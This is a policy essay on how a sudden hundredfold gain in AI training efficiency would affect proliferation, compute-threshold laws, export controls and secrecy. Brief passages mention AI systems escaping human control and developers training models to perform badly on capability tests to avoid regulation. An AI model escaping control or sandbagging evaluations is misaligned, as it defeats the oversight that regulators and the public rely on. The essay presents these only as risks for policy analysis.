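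Other actors could be held back by a lack of data, particularly the expert demonstrations that leading companies buy. A leap in sample efficiency would reduce the data they need as well as the compute, but after a leap that saved only compute they would still need just as much data.

Finally, a group that can train a model may not be able to run many copies of it. With 158 H100s, it could run about one copy for every 11,000 that OpenAI could run on all the chips it used at the end of 2025. Having so few chips would limit an attack on thousands of companies at once, or an attempt to automate AI research, but it would do little to stop someone who needs only one copy to help make a weapon.

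### Could there be tens of thousands of builders?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes predicts that once researchers develop the brain-like method he has in mind, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligent system from scratch, far more than current methods would allow. He concludes that knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running would help governments only slightly.

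Byrnes doesn't show how he arrived at that number. Given his estimate of the compute, a training run would cost about $3,000. Hundreds of millions of people could pay that, so the limit would have to be skill. He also guesses that getting from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research, which would cost about $10 million at $350,000 per person-year. Others would need even less if they could build on published work.

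His forecast therefore depends on how much research the method needs as well as how much compute. If the method ran on one gaming card but took 10,000 person-years to perfect, the work would cost $3.5 billion, and only large companies and governments could do it first. Their results could still leak, and it would then be very hard to limit the number of builders because the method needs so little compute.

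### Do small developers catch up?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that developers with tiny budgets will eventually build models nearly as good as the best. They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. For both, better chips and methods together multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 each year.

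Their argument relies on diminishing returns. They use this equation for a language model's loss:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

Multiplying effective compute, C, by 100 roughly halves the part of the loss above 1.7. A hundredfold efficiency gain that reached everyone would therefore roughly halve the gap in loss between a rich developer and a poor one, even though the ratio of their compute would stay the same.

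With gradual progress, the leader's advantage in loss grows for about three years from the time when $1,000 was a frontier budget, then shrinks. With an older estimate of the exponent, the advantage peaks after about ten years. The evidence from real models is mixed. The gap between the best models and those that are cheap to run has closed quickly. To compare training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute, and on that measure the gap looked constant or growing.

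A small gap in loss may still be a large gap in what models can do. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show that whether small developers catch up depends on how one measures ability. They prove that small developers always catch up on a measure with a ceiling, such as the share of hour-long tasks a model completes, which can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, they catch up only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than log log C). In chess, for example, a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage over the phone against people, but it can still beat the phone.

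Some dangers grow little once a model passes a certain capability threshold. For example, if a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm is already possible. Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to reach such thresholds eventually. Other dangers depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, or whether the attacker can outwit an active defender. For these dangers, the developers with the most compute may keep their advantage.

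Both papers are about the long run. Fogelson and colleagues accept that the gap can widen for years before it closes, and that secret methods would delay the closing. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that their equation still applies when models learn from their own practice instead of human text. A new learning method might change the equation entirely, so its prediction that a leap would halve the gap is most reliable for improvements to today's methods.

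### Would developers buy fewer chips?

If training became a hundred times cheaper, the leading developers might buy more chips. A better method makes a large run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a stronger model, and people find more uses for AI when it is cheaper. In early 2025, after DeepSeek matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the compute, many commentators predicted that the leaders would buy fewer chips, while Epoch AI argued that they would buy more. Spending on AI compute had by then risen more than a thousandfold while methods were improving quickly.

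More efficient technology doesn't always increase spending. Cars with better fuel economy generally haven't led people to use more fuel in total. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 and then fell as a share of the economy, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI's argument depends on AI becoming able to replace a lot of human work. In that case, spending could grow towards what employers now pay in wages, about 60% of American GDP, compared with 0.6% for all computing hardware.

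So far, spending has kept rising. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. The median rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40%, and linked the shortage to demand for Claude and open models and to demand from new AI companies.

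A sudden gain could push chip rents up further, because everyone who learned the method would look for chips at once. If rents doubled, the run in the example would cost $14 million after a hundredfold gain instead of $7 million. Rents would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the gain, so higher prices would slow small developers without keeping them out. A shortage might delay them more than higher prices would, if large companies had already reserved the available chips for months ahead.

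### Would the leaders' stronger systems protect everyone else?

Large investors also benefit from an efficiency gain, so they might use their better models to defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where a leading model could find a software flaw before a weaker model exploits it. Large investors can also run far more copies of their models, which helps even if latecomers' models are just as good.

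This defence takes time as well as ability, because someone has to write each fix and users have to install it. The Firefox attacks described earlier worked because users hadn't yet received the fixes. After a leap, the leader might have a much stronger model than its followers but only a few months' head start, and a better model doesn't make hospitals and water companies update their systems faster.

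In biology, the attacker may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model. Vaccines and drugs also take time to test, manufacture and distribute, and better AI shortens those steps less than it shortens design.

For systems that might escape human control, Fogelson and colleagues point out that the effect of having more builders depends on whether a single uncontrolled system can cause a catastrophe. If many well-behaved systems can contain a few dangerous ones, more builders could even make the world safer. If one uncontrolled system is enough, the least careful builder determines the risk. Suppose each builder independently had a 1% chance of losing control of such a system. The chance of at least one failure would be about 10% with ten builders and about 95% with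 300. The 1% is invented, and the totals would change if builders shared methods, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. But to offset a thirtyfold increase in the number of builders, either each builder would have to be about thirty times less likely to fail, or the leaders' systems would have to stop nearly all of the failures.

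## What would a leap do to laws that rely on compute thresholds?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. The European Union, California and New York all have one. After a hundredfold algorithmic leap, a developer could train a model below all three thresholds that matches one above them. The European Commission could still decide to apply its rules to that particular model. California and New York would have to pass new laws, and rivals would probably copy the method before they did.

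### The thresholds as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act then treats it as a model with systemic risk, meaning one that could do large-scale harm. That total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and may argue that the model is safe.

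A smaller model can also qualify if tests show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists what it should consider, including the training data, the number of users, and how independently the model can act. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure, and Article 51 names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. Since August 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have the model withdrawn.

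California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Only large developers face the law's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

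New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 gave it the same two tests as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out the remaining differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers must also register with a new state office, which can write rules to carry out the Act and will recommend updates in yearly reports from 2028. However, the 10^26 figure is part of the statute.

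President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold appears to have replaced it. Congress could also remove California's threshold, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

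### A model that drops below every line

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and finds that it gives substantial help with making biological weapons. Someone then discovers a method with a hundredfold gain at that scale. An equally capable model now takes

2 × 10^26 ÷ 100 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

A hundredfold efficiency gain would cut a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^24, which is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American ones. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from about $280 million to $2.8 million, and 630 H100s could finish the run in three months.

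The new model still counts as general-purpose in Europe. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for that category, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the category's basic duties.

| Law | Duties for the 2 × 10^26 model | Duties for the 2 × 10^24 model |
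|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, plus the basic duties | Basic duties only (a copyright policy, a summary of the training data and, for models that aren't open-source, technical documentation), unless tests or a Commission decision bring back the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report, report serious incidents; large developers also need a safety framework and risk assessments | None for this model |
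| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus registration for large developers | None for this model |

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who warn of catastrophic risks, and the risk can come from a foundation model of any size. After a leap, safety staff at a company that had already trained a frontier model would therefore still be protected if they reported dangers from a model trained with far less compute. A new team that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, so the law would not protect its staff.

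The European fallback also has a weakness, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of with a fixed level of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), written by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, explains that high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the leading companies use the same leap to build much stronger models, the 2 × 10^24 model no longer matches the most advanced ones, although it is just as dangerous as before. The Commission could still try to designate it because of its impact.

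A small team would also fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. Even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would need no safety framework and face no fines under the law unless it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a start-up can build. Flapping Airplanes, for example, raised $1 billion in October 2026 and had no product. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

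The leap would also let large companies build more capable models without crossing the thresholds. With the new method, a model just below the European threshold would be as capable as one that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4. A model just below the American thresholds would match one that would have taken 10^28. The leading companies' biggest models would probably still cross the thresholds, but their smaller models could be very capable and carry few legal duties.

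These laws mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information. They don't stop anyone from training a model, and a criminal group would ignore them. A leap would deprive governments of early warning about developers who obey the law, including careless ones.

### Why not lower the line?

To cover the model in the example, governments would need a threshold below 2 × 10^24 FLOP, such as 10^24. Any such threshold would also cover DeepSeek-V3, a much weaker model trained in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

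Many other older models would be in the same position. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by about the start of 2025. A threshold of 10^24 would cover only some of those, but the number has grown since, and a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million. Erben and colleagues forecast that between 25 and 2,007 models would exceed even 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. They want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because thorough assessments require scarce experts.

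A lower threshold could apply only to models trained after a certain date, an option that Erben and colleagues mention. This would exempt DeepSeek-V3. But it would still cover every harmless model above the threshold that a university or small company later trained by the old method, and those developers would have to do paperwork for risks their models don't pose.

### Slow erosion and sudden leaps

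Ordinary progress weakens a threshold too, but gradually. Take a model that used ten times as much compute as the threshold. Another developer can match it from below the line after about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after one year if it improves tenfold. This has probably already happened in Europe. GPT-5 was well above the European line, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well within six months, was probably below it. (The compute estimates are uncertain, and the legal total for Kimi K2.5 could be higher if Moonshot generated a lot of its own training data.)

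At the same time, growing budgets push more unremarkable models over a fixed threshold. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, which the Commission had not done by July 2026. Ordinary progress therefore gives regulators reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. A sudden leap would make the case for lowering it much stronger, and if a regulator had just raised it tenfold, the gap between the threshold and the compute needed to build a dangerous model would be ten times wider.

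California's yearly review suits gradual efficiency gains better than a leap. Suppose a company publishes a hundredfold gain in February 2027, a month after the first recommendations are due. The next ones are due by January 2028. SB 53 took almost nine months from proposal to enactment, and at that pace a new definition would become law around the end of September 2028, about 20 months after the leap. At the pace of recent copying, other developers would finish their first models five to ten months after the leap. Legislators could act without waiting for the review, but they would have to be unusually quick.

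The Commission can move faster because it doesn't need a new law to change its threshold. The European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year and emergency procedures for unexpected breakthroughs. They argue that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. That claim is stronger than the history of optimisation supports, but an emergency procedure would be little burden if nobody needed it.

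A government could also set its threshold low from the start, as a safety margin. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes this because fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would. A thirtyfold margin would cover a tenfold leap in efficiency but not a hundredfold one.

### Are thresholds still worth having?

Defenders of thresholds see them as a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the best measure for choosing which general-purpose models to scrutinize. It rises with a model's abilities and risks, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. The Institute for Law and AI's article agrees and recommends using the threshold to decide which models to test directly.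 It adds that developers can't easily stay below the threshold without making a weaker model, and that the cost of a large training run keeps small companies and academics out of the law's reach.

After a leap, developers could still count operations in advance, and auditors could still check the count. But a developer could stay below the threshold without building a weaker model, and the exemption for small developers would cover people who can build dangerous systems.

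Erben and colleagues argue that a threshold should identify the models at the frontier, so that governments learn early what is coming, and that other rules should deal with the same abilities once they spread to models trained with less compute. The leaders will still do the largest training runs after a leap, so a threshold could still identify frontier models. But the argument depends on the leaders reaching a dangerous capability well before everyone else. If the leap spreads quickly, a follower might reach that capability within a few months of the leader, and governments would have little time to use what they had learned.

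Critics think compute was already a poor guide to a model's ability. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between the two is increasingly unpredictable, that smaller models often beat larger ones, and that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply mainly that the Commission can designate smaller models individually, so the threshold doesn't have to catch everything. That reply works for Europe, but California and New York have no such power.

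CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a threshold based on one number departs from the AI Act's aim of treating all technologies alike. After a leap, this would also be a practical problem, because developers of equally dangerous models would have different duties depending on how they trained them.

Caputo argued more broadly in January 2025 that nearly every major AI law assumes progress comes from ever larger pre-training runs, and that those runs seemed to be reaching their limits. Training runs have kept growing since then, so he was probably too early about the limits. But his concern about enforcement also applies to a leap. He thinks the EU's power to designate models works in practice because officials have only a few leading companies to watch. If several hundred organisations could build a model that warranted designation, the Commission might not know that most of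 them were trying.

### How would the alternatives cope?

Lawmakers have used or considered several other tests. The table shows whether each would cover the 2 × 10^24 model if a large company built it, and if a small team did.

| Test | Large company | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | No | No |
| Threshold tied to the largest known run | No | No |
| Effective compute | Yes, if the regulator knows the gain | Yes, if the regulator knows the gain |
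| Training cost above $100 million | No | No |
| Company's revenue or total spending | Yes | No |
| Distillation clause | Only if a frontier model was the teacher | Only if a frontier model was the teacher |
| Capability tests | Yes, once someone tests it | Yes, once someone tests it |
| Designation by a regulator | Yes, once the regulator notices it | Yes, once the regulator notices it |

Erben and colleagues describe a threshold that automatically stays at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times too high to cover the example. It would rise further if the leading developers responded to the leap with larger runs.

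A threshold in effective compute would adjust for better methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^24 × 100 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP and stay above all three thresholds. However, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that nobody has agreed on how to calculate effective compute. The efficiency gain depends on the test and the size of the training run, and the inventor of a secret method might be the only one who knows how large the gain is.

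Cost tests do worse than compute thresholds because cheaper chips also lower the cost of training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. New York's first version of the RAISE Act had a similar requirement, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The model in the example costs $2.8 million to train, far below the $100 million threshold.

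Rules that apply to companies instead of individual models would work better for the leading developers. A law could cover every model from a company above a certain size, however little compute each one took. SB 53 doesn't go that far, because the safety framework it requires has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a test of company size would miss small teams. Counting users has a similar flaw. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, proposes a way to measure how many people use a model directly. That makes sense for harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but a model with only one user could still help that person build a weapon.

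New York's original Act also covered some models made by distilling a frontier model, but the 2026 amendment dropped that clause. Such a clause would be useful against distilled copies, because training them may take very little compute. It wouldn't apply to a team that used the new method to train a model from scratch. Regulators would also have to prove where the training data came from, which is difficult when developers mix the outputs of many models. Erben and colleagues cite a public dataset that draws on 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute.

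Capability tests measure the danger directly, so a leap wouldn't make them less accurate. But a government can run them only once the model exists, when someone may already have stolen or published it. Testers can also miss an ability, or a developer can train the model to do badly on purpose. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons also takes rare expertise and secret information. If hundreds of developers could build such a model, officials would need an easy way to decide whom to test first, which compute thresholds now provide.

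European regulators already have some of the information they need to make that choice. Developers of general-purpose models must document how much compute they used and hand over the figure on request, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing such figures with test scores to find developers who under-report. The same comparison could reveal a leap, because if a model does far better than expected from its reported compute, the developer either under-reported or used a much better method. California and New York don't collect this information about models below their thresholds.

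Once the Commission noticed the model, it could designate that model without changing the threshold for anyone else. This is probably the best legal tool for a leap, although an order to withdraw an open-weight model wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. American lawmakers could create a similar power. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that Congress can let an agency put a rule into effect first and ask for comments afterwards, which would remove much of the delay.

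Caputo suggests that when there are too many developers to watch, regulators should track methods instead, because there will be fewer promising methods than companies using them. Regulators could then look for any model built with a new method, whoever trained it. This seems workable for a published method. A company that kept its method secret could avoid regulators' notice until it released a model, and perhaps for longer if it used the model only internally.

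## Can export controls, secrecy or limits on research slow the spread?

Governments and companies could slow the spread of a sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency, but they probably couldn't stop it once a full description of the method was public. Chip export controls would still limit experiments and large-scale use, though not the training run itself. Secrecy could delay rivals by months or perhaps years, as long as nobody leaks the method or finds it independently. Strict limits on training and research could delay the spread further, but if the gain were large enough, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce those limits.

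### Chip export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, describes how Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting American chips through cloud services, smuggling chips in through shell companies and stockpiling them before the rules took effect. In January 2026 the US loosened the rules by reopening a route for selling Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, think these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term but don't seem to weaken China's push to make its own chips. Their institute, IST, notes that Congress was also considering limits on access to chips through the cloud.

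Chinese developers are still short of chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, describes compute as a real constraint, but one that developers can partly work around. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, says US export controls on chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead.

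After a leap, export controls would no longer prevent China from training models at today's level. A hundredfold gain would cut a run like Grok 4's to about 1,580 H100s for three months. The A100, a chip from 2020, does a little under a third of the work of an H100, so about 5,000 A100s would be enough. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 of them before the controls began. The US can't take back chips sold years ago, so new limits on sales would come too late. Cutting off cloud customers works immediately, but it gets harder as the number of chips needed falls, because dozens of companies rent out clusters of a few hundred chips.

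Export controls would still limit what a rival could do with the new method. A developer without its full details might need ten times as much compute for experiments as for the final training run, and one with a few thousand chips could run relatively few copies of the finished model. Hampton adds that many efficiency gains reduce training compute by making the model use more compute each time someone runs it. A shortage of chips therefore matters more after training.

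It is less clear whether the controls slow research. Barnett thinks they are unlikely to, because about half of the improvements he studied needed no more than eight H100s. Hampton gives a counterexample. Around the time OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, a Chinese laboratory was developing similar techniques but lacked the compute to apply them to clips longer than a few seconds. Both can be right, since finding a method often takes far fewer chips than getting the full benefit from it. Barnett also thinks a shortage of compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it, which would most help small developers everywhere.

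Whether export controls are worth keeping after a sudden efficiency gain depends on their purpose. If the US has ten times as much compute as China and both learn a method with the same gain at every scale, the ratio stays at ten to one, and the controls still help keep China behind. If the gain grows with scale, the American lead in effective compute widens. But a dangerous capability takes a certain amount of effective compute, and a country can reach that amount while still far behind the leader. Hampton calls algorithmic progress a potential hole in the controls if the aim is to keep a capability out of China altogether.

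The controls also do little to restrict developers elsewhere. Many of the organisations that could build a Grok 4-level system after a hundredfold gain are in countries where anyone can buy or rent the chips. As an article in Lawfare points out, limits on inputs don't affect the incentives to build AI, such as the vouchers for computing time that Beijing offered in 2026.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

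A government can also try to control the knowledge itself. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of some and require a licence for the rest. Until the final rules take effect, exporters have to register transfers in advance. A commerce ministry spokesperson said one aim was to prevent technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻.

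The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the tests for large models. The core technology of a model needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

A hundredfold efficiency gain would let a developer build a very capable model while staying below the first limit, and perhaps the second. The ranking test would still cover that model, but only until ten better ones existed. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models appear.

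The draft's largest gap is that it excludes technology that developers have already released as open source or described in academic papers. According to 荣, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten but is exempt because DeepSeek published its parameters, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is covered. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, explains that developers who want to release restricted technology as open source would get a licence almost automatically. A Chinese company that found a large efficiency gain could therefore probably publish it within days, though the ministry would at least learn from the filing that the method existed.

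The draft would do more to stop a company from selling a secret method abroad. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Reversing a sale can't recover knowledge that employees have already shared.

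### American controls on AI models

The US has twice tried to control finished models, and neither attempt lasted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models. The Commerce Department argued that exports to any country, even an ally, made countries such as China more likely to get the technology, according to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

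In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restriction less than three weeks later. In return, Anthropic promised to find and deal with security risks early, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government when it sees malicious use (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

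The order shows that a government can quickly stop the use of a model that one company keeps on its own computers. It would not have stopped another company from training a similar model. Preventing that would require controlling the training method, which is much harder. American export law can treat telling a foreign national about a controlled technology as an export, even if both people work in the same California office. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a rule on training methods would affect ordinary conversations between colleagues. Published research is generally exempt. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) identifies the open-source nature of AI software as a complication for these laws.

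### The attempt to control encryption software

The closest precedent for controlling an algorithm is encryption. Until 1996 the US classed strong encryption software as a weapon, so sending it abroad without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so PGP's supporters published its code in print. Volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption method. Federal judges ruled in 1996 and 1999 that the US constitution protects source code as speech, and the government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

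The controls still had an effect for several years. Software companies needed licences to sell abroad, so they shipped versions with short encryption keys that were easy to break. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The controls delayed strong encryption in products that most people used, but they didn't keep it from anyone determined to have it. They also did lasting damage, because support for the weak encryption stayed in software after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it.

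AI training methods would be easier to control than PGP in one respect, because PGP ran on any home computer, whereas a training method is of little use to someone without thousands of chips. A sudden efficiency gain would reduce that advantage. After a thousandfold gain, a group would need about 158 H100s to match Grok 4. If a method ever worked on one gaming card, controlling it would be about as hard as controlling PGP.

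### Secrecy inside companies

A company that discovers a large efficiency gain has a commercial reason to keep it secret, so secrecy doesn't require a new law. Companies have already become more careful about what they publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some important papers on generative AI by six months.

Protecting a method is different from protecting a model. Suppose a model has 5 trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying the model takes

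5 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^8 bits per second = 400,000 seconds ≈ 4.6 days

A company can limit how much data leaves its buildings and notice a transfer this large. But a twenty-page description of the method would pass through the same connection in less than a hundredth of a second, and a researcher could simply remember it. The main protection is to give each team only the part of the method it needs. This slows the company's work, because colleagues can't find errors in a method they don't know about. Restricting knowledge this way also becomes harder as the company grows, and a larger efficiency gain gives thieves and rival employers more reason to seek the method.

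Nuclear physics suggests that withholding research can slow rivals, but also alert them. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing a German bomb, asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published an important result anyway. American physicists later withheld some work, including a measurement showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists, who had tested less pure graphite, judged it unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. The missing measurement may have delayed them considerably, though historians disagree about how much. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer contained papers on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

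Secrecy therefore works best when outsiders don't know there is anything to find. An AI company can't easily hide that it has found something while selling a model that is far better or cheaper than its rivals'. It could keep the model for internal use, but then the public and the government might not know about it either, and only the company would benefit. Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers set up ways to tell governments about dangerous capabilities. Developers could report a new method in the same confidential way, although each person told would make a leak more likely.

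### An international cap on training and research

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored sites. Intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, power use and informants, and inspectors would check how their owners use them.

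Because better methods would make permitted training runs more capable, the coalition would also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that new development methods could weaken it.

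Sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would complete about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The table converts the proposed limits into the compute the old method would have needed.

| Efficiency gain | Largest approved run (10^24 FLOP) is worth | One year on 16 unmonitored H100s is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 100-fold | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
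| 1,000-fold | 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 |

After a thousandfold gain, an approved run could produce a model well beyond Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A group with 16 hidden H100s would do the equivalent of at least a third of Grok 4's training in a year. The group would break the agreement after about 18 days, when its run passed 10^22 FLOP, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice.

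The coalition could respond by lowering the limits. To cancel out a hundredfold gain, it would have to cut the limit from 16 H100s to 0.16 of one, which is less than a single fast gaming card. Inspectors would then have to track ordinary home computers. The best argument for restricting research as well as chips is that a gain that large may make the chip limits unenforceable.

### Would research limits work?

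Forethought argues that such research limits are less necessary under a cap on the size of training runs than MIRI assumes. MIRI's plan relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Most of this progress may have come from methods whose gains grew as training runs got larger. If a cap stopped runs from growing, those gains would stop growing too, and efficiency would improve more slowly than MIRI estimates.

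This is a good reason to expect slower ordinary progress under a cap, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden large gain. The Transformer was already 29 times as efficient as an LSTM in runs of about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the proposed ban's threshold. A comparable discovery could still be valuable under the cap. Better training data has also brought large gains in small models, and a cap wouldn't stop people from improving that data. Forethought itself warns that past progress may be a poor guide to what researchers will find.

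Forethought also argues that research limits would be less effective if training runs kept growing. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly made version might be 100 times better than an LSTM at today's scale, compared with 1,000 times for a well-made one, so a researcher wouldn't need much skill or luck to notice the improvement. Larger runs may also make new kinds of improvement possible. Research limits would therefore be easiest to maintain under a strict cap on the size of training runs, where Forethought thinks they are least needed.

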